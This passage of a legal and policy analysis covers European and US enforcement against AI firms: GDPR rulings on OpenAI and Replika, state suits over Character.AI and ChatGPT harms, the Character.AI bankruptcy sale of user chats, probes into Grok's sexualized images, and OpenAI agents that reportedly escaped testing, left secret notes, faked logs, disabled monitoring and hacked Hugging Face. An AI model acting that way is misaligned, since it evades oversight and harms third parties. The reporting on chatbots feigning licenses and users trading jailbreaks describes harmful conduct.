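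Wilson Sonsini's *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026), a notice about a client's win, correctly reports that OpenAI won, but the ruling gives other developers no guidance on whether they may train models on personal data scraped from the web.

### Replika and the "only" generative AI fine

The Garante also fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, so a fine against a generative AI company remains. Readers could easily conclude otherwise, because PPC Land calls the annulled penalty the only GDPR fine ever imposed on a generative AI launch, and Christakis subtitled his commentary "A Lot of Noise, One Fine, Zero Survivors".

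The Garante had blocked Replika in February 2023, nearly two months before it blocked ChatGPT, because of risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. In May 2025 it announced a €5 million fine against Replika's developer, Luka. It found that at the time of the block Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data, had an inadequate privacy policy and did not check ages, although the company said it excluded minors. The Garante opened a separate inquiry into how Luka had trained the model behind the service.

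Christakis's claim is narrower than his subtitle. He writes only about decisions on ChatGPT's launch period, from November 2022 to March 2023, and there he appears to be correct that Italy issued the only fine. The Garante also judged Replika's conduct in the same few months, but Replika had been available for years by then. The Rome reasoning would threaten the Replika fine only if Luka had a recognised EU establishment when the Garante decided.

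### Changed products and uncollected fines

Christakis makes the best case that European authorities change AI products even when their fines fail, although he also criticizes the lack of formal decisions. Italy obtained changes to ChatGPT within weeks. In June 2024 the Irish authority persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train models on Europeans' public posts. Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices, better ways to object and technical safeguards, such as removing identifying details. The Irish authority also went to court in 2024 over X's use of posts to train its chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop.

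He goes too far in saying that none of OpenAI's changes would have happened voluntarily. Other governments were asking questions too, and a company selling subscriptions to businesses would have needed a proper privacy notice before long. Still, OpenAI made the changes while the service was blocked, and they match what the Garante asked for, so the authority at least decided when they happened. The changes were modest. Users got more information and a way to opt out, but the model OpenAI had already trained stayed in use.

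Others judge enforcement by the fines and conclude that it has no effect. In the same month as the OpenAI ruling, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon. It largely upheld the breaches but faulted the regulator for not assessing whether Amazon was to blame. PPC Land cites a count in which about €2.8 billion of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines since 2018 is either annulled or under challenge, but the challenged fines may still be upheld. The same caveat applies to noyb's often-repeated claim that Ireland has collected only 0.6% of its fines against large companies, since billions of euros are waiting on appeals.

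Clearview is much stronger evidence for the pessimists, because its EU fines are final and it does not pay them. The outcome probably differs from OpenAI's mostly because OpenAI wanted Italian users and lost them overnight, while Clearview says it has no EU customers to lose. Exclusion from the market seems to be an authority's best threat against a foreign AI company, but it works only on companies that want to be in that market. DeepSeek is somewhere in between, since the Garante has blocked it in Italy and the company has so far not made the changes that would end the block.

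The Rome judge listed urgent measures among the exceptions to Ireland's authority, so the Garante could presumably still block ChatGPT in Italy temporarily if it showed an emergency, though it could not fine OpenAI for the same conduct afterwards.

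## State lawsuits over chatbots: Character.AI and ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked the companion chatbot Replika in 2023 because of risks to children. American states first sued over similar risks almost three years later, after families had gone to court.

Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character Technologies in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had died by suicide that February. The company runs Character.AI, an app on which people talk to AI characters, many of them created by other users. Garcia alleged that the chatbots had drawn her son into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. Illinois and several other states began investigating the company after that suit, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI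 Bankruptcy* (2026).

More families sued, including the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, who brought a similar case against OpenAI over ChatGPT in August 2025. Such suits can compensate a family, but they often end in private settlements. Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, settled suits in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. An attorney general can ask a court to order changes to the product for everyone in the state, and under consumer protection law usually doesn't have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death.

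The attorneys general began with letters. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of State Attorneys General Issues Letter to AI Industry Leaders* (2025) describes one that 44 of them sent in August 2025 about children's safety. Another coalition wrote that December about chatbots that flatter users or feed their delusions. A company that receives such a letter will find it harder to claim later that it didn't know about the problem. The Kansas Attorney General warned AI companies that if they had exaggerated the safety of their products, they "may have to answer for it in Kansas", and the state sued OpenAI in October 2026.

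The FTC instead opened a study in September 2025, ordering Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm, make money from engagement and limit children's use. It used a power to demand information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The agency can open cases based on what it learns, but these studies are slow. Its report on social media and video streaming companies came out in September 2024, almost four years after the orders. At that pace, a report on companion chatbots would appear in 2029. Meanwhile, most of the public enforcement has come from the states.

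### Kentucky and Pennsylvania

On January 8, 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Attorney General Russell Coleman alleged that Character.AI encouraged suicide and self-injury and exposed minors to sexual conduct, violence and drugs. Some characters came from children's shows such as *Paw Patrol* and *Bluey*, and others called themselves psychologists, therapists or doctors.

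None of the five counts in Kentucky's lawsuit is a product liability claim, although the state uses product liability language in calling the app "defective and unreasonably dangerous". The main count relies on the state's Consumer Protection Act, which bans unfair, false, misleading or deceptive practices. Kentucky alleges that the company deceptively called children's safety a "top priority" and presented the platform as age-appropriate and well moderated while it knew about harmful conversations.

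In its unfairness claim, Kentucky alleges injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid, as the FTC did against Rite Aid. It also calls the company's conduct "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous". That phrase comes from an older FTC test, which the agency stopped using as a separate ground for unfairness in 1980. Many states still accept it, so their attorneys general can challenge conduct as unfair on more grounds than the FTC can.

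The other counts concern children's data and the money the company made. Kentucky alleges that Character.AI collected conversations from children under 13 without their parents' consent and used them to improve its model. One of these counts relies on a state privacy law that had been in force for a week when the state sued.

The evidence that Character.AI knew of the dangers is mixed. Kentucky also sued its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had worked on LaMDA, a chatbot that Google decided not to release because of safety concerns. Shazeer later said that large companies worry about products "that can say anything" and that Character.AI wanted to "launch as fast as we can". These remarks show that he knew of some risk, but not necessarily of danger to children. Kentucky also quotes the company as saying that its characters are "good at pretending to be real". That line comes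 from a help page for users who suspected that a human was typing, so the company could argue that it was telling them the truth.

The allegations about weak safeguards are that children could enter a false birth date and avoid the weekly reports to parents by changing the email address on the account. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s. Kentucky replied that children could still get around the ban and that the company could reverse it at any time. Character.AI said it had gone "much further than the law requires", according to LegalReader.

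Kentucky is seeking an injunction, the company's profits from the alleged violations, and $2,000 for each willful violation. The total penalty would depend on how a court counted violations. If it counted one violation for each of 10,000 Kentucky children, the penalty would be $20 million. Counting every conversation would make it far larger.

Kentucky at first withheld some of the best evidence from the public version of its complaint. It had obtained company documents under a confidentiality agreement and blacked out passages based on them, including users' complaints. The state released the full complaint in October 2026, according to BriefTea's *Kentucky Unredacts Character.AI Lawsuit*, a short summary of a report in The Verge.

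Pennsylvania brought a much narrower case on May 1, 2026. Its Department of State, which licenses doctors, sued Character.AI under the Medical Practice Act, which forbids unlicensed people from presenting themselves as medical professionals. A state investigator had talked to a character described as a "doctor of psychiatry". It claimed to have attended medical school, practiced for seven years and held licenses in the UK and Pennsylvania, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice*. The license number it gave was invalid, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*. When asked whether it could assess someone for antidepressants, the chatbot answered, "Well technically, I could", according to Engadget's *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors*.

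Pennsylvania's theory is easier to prove than Kentucky's, because the state doesn't need to show that anyone followed the advice or suffered harm. But it is hard to decide who claimed to be a doctor, since the law was written with human impostors in mind and users create many of the characters. The company also displays a disclaimer telling users not to rely on chatbots for professional advice, though the state can answer that this means little when the character claims to have a license. The order Pennsylvania requested would stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals, but it wouldn't address a character that encourages self-harm without claiming any qualifications.

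### The bankruptcy and the chats

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company asked to sell all or most of its assets "free and clear" of other parties' claims. Bankruptcy does not normally stop a state from enforcing its consumer protection laws, but a state that wins a penalty has to wait for payment alongside other creditors. The sale could also weaken the injunction Kentucky seeks, which would bind the company's successors, because the buyer could argue that it acquired the app free of the dispute. Suing the founders may therefore be useful, since a company's bankruptcy does not usually protect its co-defendants.

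On October 14, 40 attorneys general filed a notice asking for protections for children and consumers in any sale. They worried that a buyer could reverse Character.AI's voluntary limits on minors. They also described the data the company had collected, including conversations about mental health and relationships. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes an exchange from the filing in which a "therapist" character told a tester, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me".

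Under federal bankruptcy law, a company whose privacy policy prohibited transferring personal information generally cannot break that promise by selling the data unless the court approves the sale after hearing from a privacy ombudsman, an independent adviser. Congress added the rule in 2005, after the failed toy retailer Toysmart tried to sell its customer list.

Character.AI argued that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer, while the states pointed to the policy's statement that the company does not sell personal information for money. Both could be right about the wording, because privacy policies often promise not to sell data but make an exception for a sale of the whole business. The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, joined the states in asking for an ombudsman. On October 30 the judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not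 require it, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). A week later, Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the 48-page form contract for bidders included none of the nine conditions the states had set.

The coalition had grown to 42 attorneys general when it formally objected to the sale on November 23. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), the sale covered the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Each chat was linked to the user's profile and IP address and, for users the company had flagged, to a risk score. The buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or delete data on request, and it could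 resell the data.

The states also objected to the leading bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC. The company had registered in Delaware on November 13, one day before Character.AI chose its bid as the starting point for the auction. The contract named no parent company or investors, and the only employee the bidder would have to hire was Character.AI's top lawyer. The states asked the court to reject the bidder, deny it a $350,000 fee if it lost the auction, and exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale.

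Smirks and Pangs won the auction held on December 1. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values the bid at more than $32 million, including non-cash items. The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Hong's *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (2026) reported that the opening deal was worth $10 million. Disney will pay $20 million for a permanent license to some of Character.AI's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. A year earlier, Disney had demanded that Character.AI remove Disney characters because some chatbots were sexually exploitative.

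*Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the buyer's owner as Octave Fund I, a venture fund run by the New York investment firm Octave Advisors.

The states appear to have won their most important demand, because the company says the buyer will receive no accounts or data from users under 18. The company also denies that the deal is a sale of user data to a data buyer. It says adults' information will move with the platform so that they can keep their accounts and chat histories. That explanation is reasonable, since a chat app without its users' chats would be worth much less to both them and the buyer. But the states had asked for binding conditions, and the announcement includes only a statement that the buyer is "committed" to high privacy standards.

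Excluding under-18 accounts also leaves two gaps. Children who gave a false birth date may be in the data as adults, and the sale includes the AI models, which Kentucky alleges the company improved with children's conversations. Jones argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built those models. If a court later found the training unlawful, the obvious remedy would be to delete the models, but by then another company would own them and might have changed them considerably.

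The court plans to consider both deals on December 7 and 8, and the company expects to complete them around the end of the month.

### The suits over ChatGPT

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. On October 14, the same day as the coalition's bankruptcy notice, eight more states filed separate suits in their own courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a story from the technology newsletter Platformer, lists them as Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. All except Arizona have Republican attorneys general.

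The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. According to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encouraged teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discouraged them from telling parents, friends or the authorities. Harm to adults is a larger part of these cases than of Kentucky's, although the states emphasize children most.

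Like Kentucky, the states rely on consumer protection law. They allege OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT had gone through adequate safety testing. The Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans* focuses on deception about ChatGPT's safety. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

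The suits also cover OpenAI's AI agents, which the states say hacked into other companies and lied to users. Idaho wrote of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". Combining these claims with those about harm to children may help the states portray OpenAI as neglecting safety in general, but the two kinds of claim need quite different evidence. California brought a separate suit about the agents in November.

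OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It said it wants rules for the whole industry, not for one company. It had introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, with parental controls and stronger protections around suicide and sexual content. The Associated Press notes that all of the states' allegations may predate that version. If so, that could weaken the case for an injunction, though not for penalties over earlier conduct. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, found that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

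Oregon sued in November, also over children's safety, as Campbell (2026), in *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*, reports.

The states recently succeeded against Meta, which in August 2026 agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly all of them over harm to young people on Facebook and Instagram. Meta also agreed to stronger child-safety measures. But those cases took years and concerned features such as feeds and notifications more than the words on the screen, while the harm from a chatbot often comes from its words.

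### Defect, deception or speech

The First Amendment limits a state's power to restrict speech, even harmful speech. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. In 2014 Minnesota's highest court struck down a ban on encouraging or advising suicide, although it upheld a ban on assisting one. A chatbot company can argue that a state cannot punish it for chatbot output that a person could lawfully say.

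Product liability law has a similar limit. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court ruled against two mushroom hunters who had become critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The court held that product liability covers physical objects, such as a book's paper and binding, but not the ideas in the book.

The best-known ruling on how this applies to chatbots came in Garcia's case. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. Character.AI had argued that its users have a right to receive speech. Conway accepted that the company could raise its users' rights, but said she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words assembled by a language model should qualify.

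Conway also treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as the failure to check users' ages, rather than the ideas expressed in the chats. That distinction makes sense for age checks, parental controls and time limits, which a court can assess without judging what the chatbot said. It is harder to apply to a chatbot trained to be agreeable, because the states would call that training a design choice and a company would call it a choice about what the chatbot says.

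The ruling has limited authority because it was a preliminary decision by one trial judge, and the case settled before an appeals court reviewed it. Character.AI may never fully litigate the question, because it is selling its business. The cases against OpenAI are more likely to produce an answer, and could produce several different ones because each state sued in its own courts.

This helps explain why the states lead with deception claims. The First Amendment does not protect false advertising, so a state can challenge what OpenAI said about ChatGPT's safety without settling whether ChatGPT's output counts as speech. The evidence would be OpenAI's public claims and its internal test results, much as in the DoNotPay case. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) presents Kentucky's complaint as a model for other states.

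A deception case can also fail, because courts often dismiss vague boasts as "puffery" that no reasonable customer takes literally. "Industry-leading" and "top priority" might qualify. The states will have a stronger case if they find specific, false claims about testing.

Responsibility for a chatbot's own statements is less settled. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its website chatbot's wrong answer about bereavement fares. Character.AI's "therapist" character also made a false statement about the company's own service when it promised confidentiality. But Air Canada used its chatbot to inform customers, while Character.AI offers fiction. Some users would have understood the promise as part of the story, though a distressed 13-year-old might not have.

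Deception claims also offer the weakest remedy for the harm that prompted these suits, because a company that loses on deception can comply by correcting its statements. To get the safeguards they want, the states will probably have to win on unfairness as well. The company's speech defense becomes stronger the more an injunction dictates what a chatbot may say, so an order to verify ages would be easier for the states to defend than an order to stop agreeing with users. But age checks would do little for the adults whose delusions ChatGPT allegedly reinforced.

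## Sexual images made with Grok

Regulators had a simpler case with Grok than with ChatGPT. In early January 2026, people on X, Elon Musk's social network, were posting sexualized pictures of real women and children. They had made the pictures from ordinary photos with Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI. Sharing such pictures was already a crime in many places. Within six weeks, authorities in Britain, California, Brussels and Ireland had opened investigations into the same events, so the investigations can be compared directly.

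### The editor and its safeguards

xAI gave all users Grok's image tools in December 2025, according to a later lawsuit by Virginia that Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, describes for the Associated Press. Because X had built the editor into the network, a user could take a picture from a stranger's post, have Grok undress the person and post the result on the same site. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, reports that Musk first reacted by laughing at the images.

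The attorney general of California cited an analysis of 20,000 images that Grok made between Christmas and New Year's. More than half showed people in minimal clothing, some of whom looked like children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images made with Grok at 23,000 or more, based on an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Three teenagers in Tennessee have sued, and one says abusers used her school yearbook and homecoming photos.

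Virginia alleges that Musk's companies left out protections that most large AI developers use. Grok's published system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, included an instruction to "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a minor. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

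### Who acted, and when

The start of wide reporting is hard to date exactly. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), published on January 14, quotes the state's attorney general as saying the images had spread over the previous two weeks. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacted X on Monday, January 5, so the news was already widespread by then. The table counts from January 5, and counting from New Year's Day would add four days to each figure.

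| Authority | Legal basis | First formal step | Days | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Online Safety Act | Investigation, January 12 | 7 | Open, narrowed in October |
| California attorney general | Deepfake, criminal and unfair competition laws | Investigation, January 14; demand to stop, January 16 | 9 and 11 | Under investigation in April |
| 35 attorneys general | None needed for a letter | Joint letter, January 23 | 18 | Two of them, Virginia and Oregon, sued in November |
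| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Investigation, January 26 | 21 | Undecided on December 3 |
| Irish Data Protection Commission | GDPR | Inquiry, February 16 | 42 | Presumably still open |

None of these first steps is an enforcement action, because none obliged the company to change anything. California's demand comes closest, but a cease-and-desist letter only warns of a lawsuit. Baltimore was the first American authority to go to court. It sued under its own consumer protection ordinance on March 24, 78 days after Ofcom's first contact, according to DiCello Levitt's *City of Baltimore Sues Over Grok AI's Role* (2026), a notice from the city's outside lawyers. Virginia and Oregon sued on November 23, 322 days after that contact.

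### Five legal theories

The Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, reassess it before any significant change to the service, and take proportionate steps against such content. Ofcom (2026) therefore has to show only that X's precautions were inadequate, not that any particular picture was illegal. Ofcom also tested Grok in February and March using its own accounts, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert (2026).

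The Act's scope limits Ofcom's case. It covers content that users share with each other, search results and pornography. In February Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate illegal images made in the standalone Grok app, because chatbots that only talk to their own user mostly fall outside the Act. Ofcom can therefore act on an image that Grok posts on X, but generally not on the same image if someone makes it in the app and saves it. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces UK data protection law, opened its own case the same day, covering both X and xAI.

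In October Ofcom set aside the parts of its case about protecting children from harmful content. It had found that unverified accounts could sometimes reach age-restricted pornography, a problem that had little to do with Grok and that X fixed. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the narrower case should move faster, but the regulator had not yet issued the provisional findings required before a decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

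CyberScoop noted that California opened its investigation before saying which laws xAI might have broken. Two days later, the state sent the company a cease and desist letter citing several, including criminal statutes on child sexual abuse material and a civil law on sexual deepfakes (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta gave xAI five days to say what it was doing.

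The deepfake law matters most here. Bonta used its latest version, which had been in force for only two weeks, to demand that xAI stop "facilitating or aiding and abetting" the creation of such images. The FTC had split over Rytr on whether a company is responsible when others misuse its tool. California's legislature had already settled that question for this kind of image, so Bonta did not need to stretch a general consumer law.

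The European Commission is relying on the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* lists the articles at issue as 34, 35 and 42, on assessing, mitigating and reporting risks. Vergnolle went through X's three annual risk reports and found that none of them assessed Grok. That omission is the best evidence against X, as a missing document was in the DoNotPay case. One of the reports classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X could argue that Grok was a separate product, but Vergnolle concludes from the corporate and technical links that it was either part of X or a related system, and so belonged in the reports.

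The Commission may still take a long time to decide. It opened an earlier case against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later, over deceptive design, advertising and researchers' access to data. At that pace, it would decide the Grok case in early 2028. Vergnolle also describes strong pressure from the US administration to enforce the law less.

Ireland's data protection authority leads for its EU counterparts because X's European company is based there. According to The Journal, the inquiry covers whether X had a lawful basis for processing people's photos, designed the feature with data protection in mind and assessed the risks first. Data protection law suits the victims best because it protects anyone whose photo Grok altered, including people who don't use X.

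Virginia and Oregon are suing Musk's AI companies under consumer protection law, alleging that the companies misled people about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also alleges that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was itself an unconscionable trade practice (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). Penalties can reach $2,500 per willful violation in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon.

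Deception law fits these cases awkwardly, though, because many of the people pictured never used Grok. The states argue that the companies' assurances shaped what people expected when they posted photos on X. That argument works for someone whose own post was altered by a stranger, but it is much weaker for a girl whose yearbook picture was uploaded by a classmate.

### Changes before any order

X answered Ofcom by the January 9 deadline. On the same day, Grok's image editing became available only to paying subscribers (CalMatters, 2026). Virginia's lawyers wrote that the change "simply made that generation profitable".

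The second change was more substantial. Late on January 14, the day California announced its investigation, the company said it had restricted image editing for all users, according to Reuters' *California AG sends cease and desist letter to xAI on deepfake images*. X said Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Briefly's *Ofcom continues X probe despite Grok 'nudify' fix* also mentions a location-based block on generating images of people in bikinis or underwear. Musk wrote that night that Grok was supposed to allow upper-body nudity only for imaginary adults.

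Both changes came before California's demand, and Bonta acknowledged the recent steps in his letter, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). No regulator in the table had ordered anything, but Malaysia and Indonesia had announced temporary bans on Grok. Rankin's account suggests that these bans and the wider backlash prompted the paywall. The regulators' influence cannot be separated from that of the bans and the bad publicity, but Ofcom's deadline coincided with the first change.

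How well the fixes worked is now in dispute. Virginia alleges that X's January statements were false or misleading because people could still make the images in Grok's standalone app and website. Users also openly traded "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's limits, and the companies were allegedly slow to respond. According to Popular AI, the state's investigators got inconsistent results from Grok shortly before the suit. If Virginia is right, some of the image-making moved to the standalone product, which Ofcom cannot investigate. The company, which now calls its AI business SpaceX Super Intelligence, says it acted promptly and that "bad actors" deliberately evaded its safeguards.

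In their January 23 letter, the attorneys general asked for more than xAI gave. They also wanted the company to remove existing images, act against the users who made them and let people on X decide whether Grok could edit their content, according to the U.S. Virgin Islands Department of Justice's *Attorney General Gordon C. Rhea Demands Action from xAI*.

### Why authorities moved quickly

The victims were identifiable and, unlike most rejected job applicants, could tell what had happened to them and complain. Bonta asked Californians to report images of themselves or their children.

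Evidence was also unusually easy to get. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that the AI Forensics researchers worked from 50,000 posts mentioning Grok. Regulators could tell that something had gone wrong without a subpoena or a whistleblower, though they still need company records to establish who is responsible.

Criminal law already covered part of the harm, so nobody had to argue about whether it was serious. In Britain it was illegal to possess sexual images of children, including AI-made ones, and to share intimate images of adults without consent. Creating or requesting an intimate image of an adult without consent became an offence only on February 6, a month after the flood of images.

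Finally, regulators knew X, which had a legal entity in Ireland, an open case in Brussels and staff who could answer a letter in four days.

### The smaller "nudify" services

Apps and websites that exist mainly to undress people in photos are a test of this explanation because they share two of the four features: their victims are just as identifiable, and sharing the images is just as illegal. DeepNude, the first notorious one, appeared in 2019, and its creator withdrew it within days of press coverage, before any regulator acted. Others replaced it. The first large American case came in August 2024, when San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 sites that had drawn 200 million visits in six months. Several of those sites have since gone offline or blocked Californians.

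Identifiable victims and a criminal offence were evidently not enough to make regulators act quickly. The sites lacked the other two features. Their customers usually made the pictures privately and shared them in group chats, where neither researchers nor regulators could count them. Many operators hid behind shell companies. When Italy's data protection authority blocked Clothoff, one of the best-known services, in October 2025, it acted against a company registered in the British Virgin Islands.

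Regulators may also have acted against Grok because of the scale of the problem and because some of the laws were new. According to CalMatters, research obtained by Bloomberg found that X users were posting more nonconsensual sexual images with Grok than the users of any other website. Ofcom's powers over illegal content date from March 2025 and California's updated deepfake law from January 2026, so the same regulators could not have acted as they did a few years earlier. The comparison can't fully separate these causes from the company's visibility.

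Ofcom does not always act more slowly against small services. In November 2025 it fined the operator of a nudification site £50,000 after an investigation of about six months, and its case against X has already taken longer. But the fine was for failing to check visitors' ages, which is simple to prove. It did not depend on whether adults used the site to make fake nude images of people without their consent.

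Since December 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems whose purpose is to create nonconsensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems that companies put on the market without reasonable safety measures against such uses, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). This second part could apply to a general tool like Grok, and it resembles Consumer Reports' argument that Rytr should have guarded against foreseeable misuse.

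Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule when it had not enforced its existing ones. That is a fair criticism of the Commission's handling of X, but the Digital Services Act's risk duties apply only to the largest platforms and search engines, so they would not have covered Clothoff. The ban gives authorities a much clearer case against such a service. They will still have to find its operator and, as with Clearview, get it to pay.

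## The Hugging Face intrusion and the first actions over loss of control

In July 2026, experimental AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. Nobody had told these agents to attack the company, whereas in the Grok cases people told a chatbot to make the pictures. The intrusion was a loss-of-control incident, an event in which an AI system acts outside the limits its developer set and the developer does not stop it in time.

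Several authorities have since taken steps against OpenAI, and some against its rival Anthropic.

| Authority | Step | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 state attorneys general | Joint letter, August | Demand for information |
| Alabama attorney general | Subpoena, August 24 | Investigation |
| California attorney general | Investigation, September; lawsuit, November 16 | Allegations before a court |
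| FTC | Inquiry confirmed September 30; demands in October | Investigation |
| European Commission | Questions by mid-October | Formal investigations reportedly planned |

California's lawsuit is the only enforcement action in the table, though eight states had already included claims about the agents in their October suits over ChatGPT. No authority has found that OpenAI broke the law, and no court has ruled on any of these claims.

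### What is known about the attack

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI said five days later that its own agents were responsible, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful model that OpenAI had not released. They were trying to get the answers to a hacking test that OpenAI had given them.

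OpenAI let two research nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examine what the agents had done. About 1,200 agents found a message board where agents left one another secret notes, and about 700 joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

OpenAI doesn't dispute that its agents attacked Hugging Face. The dispute is over whether the company should have foreseen the attack, and the outside review does little to settle that. It covered only June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The reviewers also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

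### California's allegations

California Attorney General Rob Bonta is suing under the state's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, according to the caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

The state alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in environments secure enough to contain them. The state says OpenAI actually broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computers.

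OpenAI's account helps the state's case. The company says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. If so, its monitoring missed hundreds of agents attacking another company for about two and a half days, which is hard to reconcile with "constant oversight." But that phrase is the state's summary of OpenAI's assurances, and a judge will want to see what the company actually promised.

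The word "oversight" may also need defining. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, reports that METR and similar groups have testified that many leading developers mainly use other AI systems to monitor models under test, or restrain them with written instructions. A company could in good faith call that continuous monitoring, though members of the public might reasonably imagine a person watching.

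The state also faults OpenAI for deliberately removing safeguards during testing. This is a weaker point, because a test of hacking ability measures very little if filters stop the model from trying to hack. But without those safeguards, the test environment had to contain the model, and the state says it was "flawed and exploitable".

According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state does not explain in its summary what counts as a loss of control. The attack on Hugging Face would count, but so might an agent briefly opening a forbidden web page. The state describes some serious examples, including attacks on code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases that held health information. In another incident, agents obtained administrator access to critical systems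 at OpenAI.

Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, adds that Bonta cites two of OpenAI's own publications. In early October, the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that more capable models were harder to supervise. Both publications help the state argue that the risk is continuing. But OpenAI volunteered these damaging facts, and a large penalty could make other developers less willing to do the same.

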